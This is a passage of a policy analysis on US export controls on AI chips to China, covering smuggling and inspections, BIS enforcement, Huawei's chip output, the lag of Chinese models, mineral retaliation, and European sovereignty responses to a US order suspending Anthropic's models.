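Inspectors can visit a data centre, compare serial numbers with export records and check that the machines are running. Avellar and Grunewald rate these visits as highly effective but too expensive to use routinely, and would save them for risky exports or sites where a location check has failed.

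Smugglers have learned to prepare for inspections. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants filled a site with non-working replica servers and put manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers on them, while the real machines were already in China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the local law firm during the inspection. Allen, a technology policy researcher, told Congress about a similar report in The Information, in which smugglers duplicated serial numbers when they heard that inspectors were coming. Inspectors would catch most such tricks by switching on a random sample of machines, and would catch more by arriving unannounced.

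Video tours cost less, but an operator can stage them or, increasingly, generate them with AI. It is more promising to ask the owner, at short notice, to send back a few chips that BIS has picked at random. A company that still has all 10,000 of its chips can do this easily, but one that has sold half of them to China will probably have to explain why some are missing. Avellar and Grunewald rate this as highly effective too, though nobody yet uses it for export controls.

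Paper records are the weakest check. An auditor can trace a chip from the manufacturer to the final data centre through invoices, shipping documents and warehouse logs. But smugglers forge documents, and the trail often ends at a small foreign reseller. Nvidia and the server makers are generally not liable for what happens after a resale unless they knew, or had good reason to know, that the reseller would divert the chips. BIS has records of what exporters have shipped, but usually not of what each data centre still holds. Records would be more useful if BIS required foreign owners to report regularly on the chips they hold, as it already does for some approved data centres.

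### BIS's enforcement resources

All of these checks need somebody to follow up on the results. BIS had a total budget of $191m in 2025, about a thirteenth of the value of the servers in the Super Micro allegations alone. CNAS calculated that the smugglers in three reported cases had probably made $140m in profit, compared with BIS's export enforcement budget of $55m a year. That budget had fallen in real terms even as BIS took on new controls on Russia and AI chips.

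The White House requested $313m for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for the 2026 fiscal year and $450m for 2027. Avellar and Grunewald think even the larger sum would leave BIS underfunded, partly because its technology is out of date. They propose that BIS accredit private auditors so that it can check more sites without hiring many more inspectors. Auditors may be lenient with the companies that pay them, so BIS would have to recheck some of their work.

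CNAS also proposes paying informants. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that their information leads to, and had paid out more than $2.2bn by 2024. This approach suits smuggling because a large shipment involves clerks, drivers and technicians who know where the servers went. An award from a $200m penalty could reach $60m, far more than most of them could expect to make from the scheme.

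### Which leaks a rule could close

The table ranks the routes by their probable importance in late 2026. Distillation and theft are hard to rank because nobody can convert a copied capability into an equivalent number of chips.

| Route | Scale | Whether a rule could close it |
|---|---|---|
| Renting abroad | About 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 | Mostly, since a few large sites hold most of the chips |
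| Smuggling | 290,000 to 1.6 million by the end of 2025 | Already illegal, so the result depends on enforcement |
| Distillation | Unknown, but widespread according to American developers | Only in part, with developers doing most of the work |
| Foreign subsidiaries | Small when the owner is known, uncertain when hidden | Mostly, if suppliers can trace the owners |
| Theft of weights | Little public evidence, but one theft could matter enormously | No, because it depends on the developer's security |

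Renting comes first because it is large and supplies the clusters that frontier training needs. It is also the easiest route to close. A big data centre uses as much electricity as a town, so it cannot be hidden, and about 94 per cent of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants is at three sites in Johor. The November rule could therefore have a large effect if BIS watches a handful of operators closely. Hindustan Times cites an analyst who thinks middlemen could lease chips in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan instead, but they would have to find a lot of spare capacity.

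A new prohibition would do little to stop smuggling, because smugglers already risk prison. Location checks and surprise inspections would do more, but mainly for chips that exporters regulated by BIS have not yet sold.

Closing one route also increases demand for the others. When the US government restricted Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, Chinese buyers turned to the black market, and the Financial Times found that more than $1bn of smuggled Nvidia chips reached China over the next three months. The rental rule gives smugglers a similar opportunity, and BIS will have to police both the data centres and the smugglers.

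## What the controls have done to Chinese AI development

People who argue about whether the chip controls work often have different results in mind. The controls could leave Chinese developers with less computing power, delay advances in their models' abilities, make the models more expensive to build, or change how developers release them, and these effects need not occur together.

### China's share of AI computing power

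Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Their share had fallen, and each of the largest American cloud companies owned more than all Chinese companies combined. Epoch AI estimated how many chips the main designers had sold, then divided them among owners using company accounts, spending figures and analysts' estimates.

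That figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, so the total was about 20 million and China's holdings were about 1 million. Adding Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would raise China's share to about 8 per cent, and rented chips would raise it further. Epoch AI later estimated, from customs records and Chinese production, that 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China.

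All these numbers may be too low. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds, because they include only verified systems and China discloses little. H100-equivalents also undervalue some of China's chips, such as Nvidia's H20, which counts as only 0.15 of an H100 despite its faster memory. But China's share would have to be several times the estimate to come close to America's.

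Large training runs also need many chips in one place. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, which draws on satellite images and company disclosures. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee.

### Huawei's chips and the memory shortage

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips. Epoch AI expects it to make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so Epoch expects their combined computing power to equal about 880,000 H100s, against 23 million for Nvidia. That is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's total, or 6 per cent at the upper end of the uncertainty range.

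The main obstacle in 2026 is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimated Huawei's production by asking how many processors each source of memory could support.

| Source of memory | Huawei chips it could support in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably made in China | 750,000 |
| Stockpiled foreign memory and memory smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

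Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the United States restricted its sale in December 2024. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. This is some of the best evidence that a particular control has had an effect, because Huawei's production has depended heavily on memory it bought before the rule. But the output figure is a forecast, and it rests on guesses about how quickly Chinese memory factories will expand and how much of their output Huawei will get.

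More memory would not be enough for Huawei to catch up. Counting only Huawei's Chinese supply, Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, so it probably won't be able to make chips beyond the 5-nanometre class this decade.

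*China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. That fits Epoch AI's figures only for Huawei processors that use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, where Nvidia's 2026 output is nearly 200 times Huawei's. If all of Huawei's chips are counted, Nvidia's output is about 25 times as large, and a hundredfold increase would take Huawei well past Nvidia's 2026 output.

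### What it costs to train on Chinese chips

Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 domestic chips. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, checked whether this was plausible. LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion for each token, the small piece of text that a model processes at a time. A standard approximation multiplies the active parameters by the number of training tokens and by six:

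6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 10<sup>25</sup> operations

Meituan said its chips had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which suggests they were an older Huawei design or something similar. Cunningham calculates that 50,000 of them could have finished the training run in about 33 days. China can probably complete a large training run without Nvidia chips, although nobody outside Meituan can verify its account and its LongCat model performs well below the leading models.

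Training on Huawei's chips is much slower than training on Nvidia's. Cunningham estimates that one Nvidia GB300 does as much training work as eight to ten Huawei chips. A cluster of 50,000 Ascend 950DTs, Huawei's best chips, might need 49 days for the final training run of a model the size of Kimi K3, while the same number of GB300s could in theory finish in about five. That run may also be only a fifth of the total work or less, because a lab first has to test designs and data on smaller models.

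Huawei's chips are more competitive for serving models to users than for developing them, because serving depends more on memory speed. Cunningham thinks three or four of them can do the work of one Nvidia GB300 in serving. Epoch AI assumes prices of $20,000 for the Huawei chip and $40,000 for Nvidia's comparable B300. At those prices, the two chips offer the same memory speed per dollar, but the B300 offers 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar. The controls therefore raise the cost of developing a model much more than the cost of serving it.

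Poor software makes it harder to train models on Chinese chips. Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that for at least the next few years developers will prefer Western chips when they can get them.

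### What Chinese companies say about shortages

In May 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, answered investors' questions in a session whose transcript later leaked. Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* quotes him as saying, "The biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources." Dinheiro Vivo's *DeepSeek diz que computação é maior desvantagem da China face aos EUA* reports that the minutes put DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies, with about a twentieth of their computing power. DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia Hopper chips.

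Huxiu, a Chinese business site that published the transcript, warns that software transcribed and edited the recording, that names and numbers may be wrong, and that neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed it. Liang was raising money, which gave him a reason to describe DeepSeek's problem as one that money could solve. But he did not play down the shortage, which could have reassured investors.

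In 2025, a Huawei executive claimed that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Huawei sells substitutes for Nvidia's chips, so it has an incentive to say this. DeepSeek's experience as a customer is better evidence of how well the substitutes work.

### How far behind the models are

Researchers usually measure a model's lag by finding when the best closed models first reached the same score. This compares open-weight models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones, but the leading open-weight models in 2026 were mostly Chinese.

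Epoch AI measures general ability by combining many benchmarks into a single index. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5. These scores are imprecise, and K2.6's could plausibly be anywhere from 148 to 159, so a difference of a month or two between models means little.

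UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months before them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a slightly longer lag for GLM-5.3 on a separate cyber index in October.

| Test | Date | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| General capability index | October 2025 | About 3 |
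| General capability index | January to May 2026 | 4 |
| British government hacking tests | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| British government hacking tests | July 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Cyber capability index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |

The trend is unclear. Chinese models' general lag grew slightly, but their lag in hacking shrank by the British measure, and the newer cyber index uses different tests from the British one.

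Public benchmarks may also overstate the abilities of open models, since developers can train for tests they have seen. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the lag by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch AI's index, the real lag would be seven or eight months. However, private tests may overstate the lag, because researchers often run open models through outside hosting companies, some of which degrade the models' performance.

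Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, points out that both Epoch AI's index and the US government's comparisons test programming with simple tools, although developers train their models to work inside much more elaborate ones. A model might therefore do better or worse in ordinary use than its score suggests.

Liang's estimate of 12 to 18 months is much longer than any of these lags. He was describing DeepSeek alone, and may have included unreleased American models in the comparison.

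### Why the lag and the shortage settle so little

To judge the effect of the controls, we would need to know how Chinese AI would have developed without them. A four-month lag behind American labs could be entirely the result of the controls, or it could have been just as long without them.

A lab can also follow closely with far fewer chips, because other developers have already shown which methods work and it can copy some abilities through distillation. Barnett cites efficiency gains of 3 to 60 times a year. A lab with a twentieth of its rivals' computing power that only waited for these gains would be about nine months behind at the fastest rate and 2.7 years behind at the slowest. Chinese labs are closer than that, so they have found other ways to make up the difference. They may use their chips more efficiently, have access to more of them than official figures suggest, or spend a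 larger share of their computing power on their main model.

Chip shortages in China are equally ambiguous evidence of the controls' effect. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI, so they would probably have bought fewer chips than the American companies even without the controls. American labs also complain about shortages. And in 2026 the Chinese government kept out many of the H200 chips that American officials had approved.

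The H200 trade is the best available substitute for the missing comparison. CFR calculated that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce until 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Progress (IFP) found that filling the orders reported in early 2026 would give Chinese labs about four times as much computing power as China could manufacture that year. These figures suggest that free trade in chips would have greatly increased China's supply of computing power, but they don't show how much better its models would have been.

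### Economists' estimates

Economists have better data on the companies that sell to China. In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) studied American suppliers whose Chinese customers became subject to export controls. They found that the suppliers' share prices were about 2.5 per cent lower around the announcement than would normally be expected, a total loss of $130bn in market value. The suppliers also became less profitable, borrowed less from banks and employed fewer people, and they tended to drop Chinese customers that the controls did not cover.

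That estimate covers many industries over several years and measures what investors expected to lose, so it is not the cost of the AI chip rules. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* puts the damage to the chip industry at hundreds of billions of dollars but shows no calculation.

Nvidia, the company that the rules affected most directly, appears to have lost much less revenue than it used to earn in China. China accounted for 19 per cent of its data-centre sales while the A800 and H800 were available and about 13 per cent from February 2024 to April 2025, according to Epoch AI. After the April 2025 restriction on the H20, Nvidia sold none in China for a quarter, and its H20 revenue fell by $4bn. But its revenue from data-centre computing fell by only 1 per cent, to $33.8bn, so sales of other chips rose by about $3.7bn. A company can replace much of the revenue it loses in one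 market when other customers want every chip it can make.

There is less evidence on Chinese firms. *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2024) used patents to measure how far the two countries' technologies had grown apart in each field. Greater separation went with more Chinese patents, but also lower productivity and market values for Chinese companies. The data end before the chip controls, and the relationship might not be causal. Still, the same pattern is plausible for AI chips, since a company can invent a lot while replacing a foreign product with a worse one.

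### Denial or self-reliance

The case that the controls worked rests mainly on manufacturing. Huawei's chips trail Nvidia's by three to four years, and Epoch AI expects them to remain that far behind until at least 2030. Chinese buyers have paid smugglers about twice the manufacturer's price for American servers, which they would not do if domestic chips were nearly as good. IFP argues that selling China more American chips would do little to slow its chip industry, because the Chinese government can create demand for Huawei's products by keeping foreign chips out of critical infrastructure. On this view, China wanted self-reliance anyway, and the restrictions on chipmaking equipment limit how quickly it can achieve it.

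Critics reply that the controls turned a government ambition into a commercial necessity. Before 2022, Chinese labs had little reason to struggle with Huawei's software. Now their engineers find faults that Huawei can fix. Epoch AI compares this process to a flywheel but considers the effect small so far. Investors also see an opportunity. Shares in CXMT, China's largest maker of computer memory, rose by nearly 500 per cent on their first day of trading in July 2026, and ByteDance signed a $7bn supply agreement with the company. Chatham House argues that DeepSeek adapted its models to limited hardware by managing memory better and training on synthetic data.

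Both sides could be right, because the controls may keep China short of computing power until 2030 and leave it with a stronger chip industry afterwards. Under Epoch AI's optimistic assumptions about memory, Huawei could make 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be at least 13 times as many as in 2026, but less than a fifth of what Nvidia may produce in 2028.

Huawei's output in 2027 should help show which of the two accounts is right. If it falls once the foreign memory runs out, Chinese factories will not have replaced what the December 2024 rule withheld. If it keeps growing without much smuggling, the critics' case will be stronger. Chinese labs' choices between American and Chinese chips would also help, but they will not reveal much about what the labs prefer while the Chinese government discourages purchases of American chips. Liang told investors that he hoped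 to buy chips at a reasonable price so that DeepSeek would not have to make its own, according to Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. This suggests that at least one leading lab regards self-reliance as second best.

Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* notes that China had been developing its own chips for years before the current AI boom. Even rapid growth at Huawei would therefore not prove that the controls had caused it.

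### Whether scarce chips encouraged open weights

A lab that is short of chips can publish its model weights and let other companies serve foreign customers, while still gaining users, recruits and a reputation. Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, links China's shift to domestic chips to efficient model designs and the recent growth of open releases.

Liang rejects this explanation for DeepSeek. In the leaked transcript, he criticised competitors who treat open source as something forced on them and described open source as part of DeepSeek's vision. He also said DeepSeek priced its service to recover its hardware costs in ten months, which left other companies little profit from hosting its models. A lab that mainly wanted others to host its models would have reason to leave them a better margin. Yet his criticism implies that some Chinese companies see openness as a necessity.

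A shortage of chips can't be the only reason Chinese labs publish their models' weights. Meta published its Llama models when it had one of the world's largest collections of chips. Alibaba has kept some of its best models closed, including Qwen3-Max in 2025, although it faced the same controls as other Chinese companies. Smaller companies also publish weights because customers abroad may not trust a Chinese service with their data. The limits on rented chips that began in November 2026 would have been a good test of whether labs publish more when they can serve fewer customers, but China's proposed export controls on models discourage publishing.

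The shortage has probably had a clearer effect on what labs publish than on whether they publish. LongCat uses about 3 per cent of its parameters for each token and Kimi K3 less than 4 per cent, which reduces the computation needed for training. Using so few parameters also makes each answer cheaper for anyone who downloads the model, including a criminal, provided they have enough memory to hold the whole model.

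### Whether any release became more careful

There is little evidence that American chip controls made any Chinese developer test a model for longer or strengthen its safeguards. A chip shortage delayed DeepSeek's R2 without making the company more cautious, since its engineers spent the time trying to get Huawei's chips to work. Zhipu kept publishing powerful models after the US added it to the Entity List. Tencent and Moonshot reduced their models' hacking abilities in autumn 2026, but China's own proposed export ban is a likelier reason than the American controls.

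The controls could plausibly lead Chinese labs to do less safety testing before release, because testing needs computing power that a lab short of chips has to take from training or paying customers. Labs do not publish enough about how they use their chips for outsiders to check whether this happens.

Any safety benefit so far has more likely come from delay. If the controls account for part of Chinese models' lag in hacking ability, they give defenders more time to use the best closed models before criminals can download something similar. That time is valuable. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users received the updates.

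American officials have also not used the threat of further restrictions to ask for such care. Reuters reports that they held off adding DeepSeek, CXMT and more than 100 other companies to a trade blacklist to avoid escalating tensions with China. DeepSeek's risk of being listed therefore seems to depend more on relations between the two governments than on how it releases its next model.

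## Retaliation, substitution and lost trust

Using an export control can weaken later ones. The targeted country may cut off something the United States needs, customers may move to suppliers that American officials cannot regulate, and allies may decide that American technology is too risky to depend on.

### Minerals in return for chips

China supplies raw materials that American chip and weapons makers find hard to replace. In December 2024, just after BIS restricted memory chips and more chipmaking machines, it banned sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and certain superhard materials to the United States. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) calls the ban retaliation for the chip controls. It cites American government estimates that China produced 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium in 2025 but only 36 per cent of its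 mined antimony, so American buyers would find the ban much harder to get around for gallium than for antimony.

Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that China put export controls on seven rare earths in April 2025, after President Trump announced tariffs on imports from around the world. These metals go into powerful magnets for motors and missiles, and exporters now need a licence for them. Licensing gives officials finer control than a ban because they can delay shipments or approve only some buyers without announcing anything.

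In October 2025 China announced rules much like the American ones on foreign-made goods. A factory outside China would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value, and officials would have reviewed sales for advanced chips case by case. Ten days earlier, BIS had extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half-owned by firms on the list. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October, China suspended its new rules for a year, and the United States suspended its new export control for the same period to keep minerals coming.

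### Controls as bargaining items

American officials used to insist that export controls were not negotiable, but they bargained with them in 2025. In May, BIS sent private letters restricting exports of chip-design software to China, and in early July it withdrew the restrictions after China agreed to speed up its rare-earth licences. Lutnick said renewed sales of Nvidia's H20 were part of the same deal.

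Trump and Xi met three more times in 2026. The first two meetings extended the trade truce to 10 January 2027 and produced a $30bn framework for reducing tariffs, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Before the third, in Shenzhen in November, Trump reportedly put off tougher limits on chips. "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there," he told reporters, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that he also suggested letting China buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years.

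The truce did not stop every new restriction. BIS announced its rule on rented chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The following week the US government blacklisted Megaspeed, the Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting chips to China, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*. But a Chinese lab would still reasonably conclude that its supply of chips depended on tariffs, minerals and the date of the next summit rather than on how carefully it tested its models.

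The United States could also, in principle, offer chip export licences in exchange for China requiring its labs to test models for safety before publishing them. The 2026 meetings produced an agreement to communicate better about AI risks, but there is no public sign that American officials offered chips in exchange for any commitment about releases.

### How China answered the November 2026 rule

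On 17 November the Chinese Commerce Ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls. The ministry threatened countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports that the ministry also said the rule ran counter to understandings between the two countries' leaders.

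A week later, China extended its pause on the gallium, germanium and antimony export ban instead of retaliating. The extension was short, from 28 November to 27 January. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes that a separate ban on sales to American military users stayed in force.

Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, offers an explanation in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. She thinks Chinese officials blame the new curbs on divisions within the US administration and see Trump as their best hope of stopping more. Reimposing rare-earth controls would wreck the truce and their relationship with him. But the short extension, which expires three weeks before the February deadline for data centres to get licences for their existing Chinese customers, keeps the threat available.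 China is also still holding back supplies during the truce. Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* reports that rare-earth shipments remain far below their level before the 2025 escalation.

The Chinese government also restricts what its own companies may buy. In 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying memory chips from Micron, an American company. In July 2025 it summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls for chips that report their location. It later reportedly told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese chips. Such measures reduce the computing power available to Chinese developers, but they also make those developers less vulnerable to American threats.

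Losing access to rented chips is harder on Chinese companies. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* reports that Tencent expects its next generation of models to take longer, that Alibaba may scale back its data-centre plans, and that bankers paused work on a $480m loan for chips at a Malaysian site meant to serve ByteDance. Miller, in *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*, mentions an argument for not restricting chip rentals, that Chinese dependence on them could have become a source of leverage. The November rule uses up much of that leverage at once. BIS could keep some of it by granting revocable licences, but only if it approves enough to keep Chinese labs dependent.

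### What customers did after the June suspension

Many European companies said that the order against Anthropic had made them want more than one supplier. In Reuters' *US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk*, several of them, Siemens, Renault, Orange and the French data company ChapsVision, describe already using a mix of American, Chinese and European models. Siemens used DeepSeek and Qwen alongside Nvidia's Nemotron. Orange compared running a Chinese model on European computers to buying a painting in China and bringing it home, because the model sends no data back. These statements show that large companies can switch, but not how much work any of them moved because of the order.

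Mistral provides firmer evidence. CzechCrunch's *ChatGPT z Paříže se přejmenoval a do kasy přiteklo 72 miliard* reports that the company raised €3bn after the suspension, in a round led by Samsung, at a valuation above €21bn. Most of the money will go into data centres rather than language models. Mistral's finance chief said companies were approaching it more often because they wanted control over their AI. But Mistral had already raised €1.7bn in September 2025, so the June order at most accelerated a trend.

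Mistral began offering GLM-5.2 on its own servers. The model comes from Zhipu, a Chinese developer that has been on the US Entity List, an export blacklist, since January 2025. A European customer worried about American export controls can therefore run Zhipu's model in France, on Nvidia chips. James Lewis of CEPA, an American think tank, predicted that buyers would turn to China because Europe had no real alternative. On this evidence, he may be right that they will choose Chinese models, but European companies may still host them.

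This kind of substitution is worse for the US government than an ordinary lost sale, because officials cannot do to a copy of GLM-5.2 on a hospital's own server what they did to Anthropic's models in June. They would keep some leverage because they could still restrict future chip deliveries to the data centre, but that leverage would no longer depend on how anyone released the model.

### Declarations and spending programmes

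European politicians reacted to the suspension within hours. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country that depends on others for technology could be "unplugged overnight". Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, told Euronews that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.

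Several of the best-known sovereign AI programmes of 2026 predate the order, so they were not responses to it. Bracy points out in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that the Commission had proposed its technological sovereignty package earlier in June, and that Canada had published its AI strategy days before. Britain had launched the £500m investment phase of its Sovereign AI Unit in April. The suspension gave supporters of these programmes a vivid example to cite. Showing that it also changed policy would require evidence that a government spent more than it had planned, or spent the money differently.

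European researchers disagreed about what to do next. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wanted an "Airbus moment", a joint European investment in models, chip design and efficient computing. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not build a competitor to Mythos. He wanted Europe to secure access instead, through contracts linked to investment in data centres and backed by a credible threat of trade measures.

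### What GPS can and cannot predict

The United States once deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate. It stopped in 2000 but could still deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that this possibility was enough to persuade Europe to fund Galileo, Russia to revive GLONASS and China to build BeiDou, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. European countries paid for Galileo even though they were close allies of the United States and already had GPS for free. They kept building it after the United States announced in 2007 that its next satellites would not be able to degrade the civilian signal.

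Governments had other reasons to build these systems, including work for their own space industries. AI also differs from satellite navigation in two ways, one that makes replacement harder and one that makes it easier. A navigation satellite can provide much the same service for a decade or more, so Europe could start late and still catch up, but a state that matched the best AI model this year would be behind again within months. However, Galileo did not begin service until 2016, whereas a company that loses access to Claude can download an open-weight model the same day. The more likely result for AI is therefore that users switch quickly to partial substitutes and very few countries build a full equivalent.

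### Whether the order was aimed at allies

Woodward and Rogoyski think the suspension showed that foreign access to American models is a privilege the US government can withdraw in days, even from allies. The government published no criteria for the order and at first made no exception for allies. A French company protecting a power station lost its best tool for finding software flaws, while the order did not restrict American criminals.

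Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, agrees that nationality is a poor guide to who is dangerous but rejects the claim that the US used a "kill switch" against Europe. Officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily for everyone, including Americans. When it declined, export control was the only power they could use immediately, and it distinguishes between Americans and foreigners. The Defense Production Act is mainly for making companies produce things, and emergency economic powers would have required Trump to declare an emergency over a foreign threat. On this account, the rule was based on nationality because of the legal power officials used, and the models became unavailable in the United States as well as in Europe.

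Christakis is persuasive about the first two weeks. His argument is weaker for what followed, because on 26 June the government restored access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American institutions while allied governments and companies waited. Officials may, however, have just started with the organisations they knew best.

The motive for a restriction matters less to a foreign customer than the power used to impose it. If the fastest power available to American officials restricts foreigners, then foreigners will again be the first to lose access in the next emergency, whoever caused it. This reputation is damaging among allies, since Drezner's research suggests that they are the countries most likely to give in to American pressure.

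### How much sovereignty a middle power can afford

Almost no state can train frontier models. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the cost of a frontier model's final training run has multiplied by about 2.4 each year since 2016 and by 3.5 each year since 2020. At those rates, a state that spent $1bn to match the leaders once would need $2.4bn to $3.5bn a year later and $5.8bn to $12.3bn the year after. It would also need researchers whom American companies pay very highly.

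Running somebody else's model is far cheaper. The table gives their rough costs.

| What the state buys | Cost | What it gains |
|---|---|---|
| A cluster of 100,000 chips | $3bn to $5bn, plus 130 to 180 megawatts of power | A chance to train frontier models, while it can keep paying |
| Domestic computers for government and critical services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | A service that no foreign government can switch off |
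| An open model adapted to a national language | Less than $10m per model | Software that large companies may not bother to provide |
| Specialists and a testing body | Tens of millions of dollars a year | The ability to judge and operate models |

Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators to run Kimi K3. Epoch AI assumes an Nvidia B300 costs $40,000, so 64 of them would cost about $2.6m, before servers, buildings and electricity. A finance ministry could afford that, though serving a whole country would take many such installations. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store their own copies of the weights, because the United States might restrict the websites and cloud companies that offer Chinese models.

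Even a rich country like Britain is far from the frontier. It has committed £2bn to expanding public computing power twentyfold by 2030. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws around 30 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain's remaining problem is mainly diplomatic, since it can buy computers and expertise but not guaranteed access to American models.

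An older model is good enough for much of a government's defensive work, such as sorting security alerts and reviewing code, but it would be less help against an attacker with a better model. The hardware also remains foreign. A state that runs Qwen on Nvidia chips no longer has to worry about losing the model overnight, but it still depends on American licences to add more chips.

### Published criteria, notice and exemptions

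In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran US export controls, argues that strict controls push buyers towards rivals, while loose ones let dangerous technology through. He sees no good solution. Woodward and Rogoyski are more hopeful and suggest governments publish their criteria and give allied defenders priority access even when they restrict everyone else. Allies, in turn, should ask for advance consultation and for remedies if they lose access.

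Published criteria would probably make export controls and sanctions more effective and drive fewer companies away. Developers would know how to avoid a penalty, and a foreign bank could check whether its supplier had met the criteria. Officials would lose some freedom to act on secret intelligence, but they could keep an emergency power for such cases if it expired after, say, two weeks unless they explained its use to a court or to Congress.

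Giving customers notice is harder, because if a model gives criminals a dangerous new ability, a month's notice would let them keep using it for that month. But officials could let customers fall back on an older model, as Anthropic already does when its classifiers block a request, and give longer notice when the fault is less urgent.

The history of satellite export controls offers some support for exempting allies. In 1999 Congress put commercial satellites under the same strict export rules as weapons, even for sales to friendly countries. European manufacturers responded by advertising satellites with no American parts, and the United States relaxed the rules in 2014. An exemption for AI could work like June's list of approved institutions, extended to allied security agencies, hospitals and power companies. It would carry some risk, since American officials reportedly worried that one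 of Anthropic's foreign partners had links to China, but officials could remove one organisation from the list without cutting off a whole country.

Allies would still have to believe the promise of an exemption. An administration that has traded chip controls for minerals could trade away an exemption too, and if the exemption were granted in a private letter, another letter could revoke it. A law would be harder to undo, and Röttger's contracts would at least give customers terms they could enforce.
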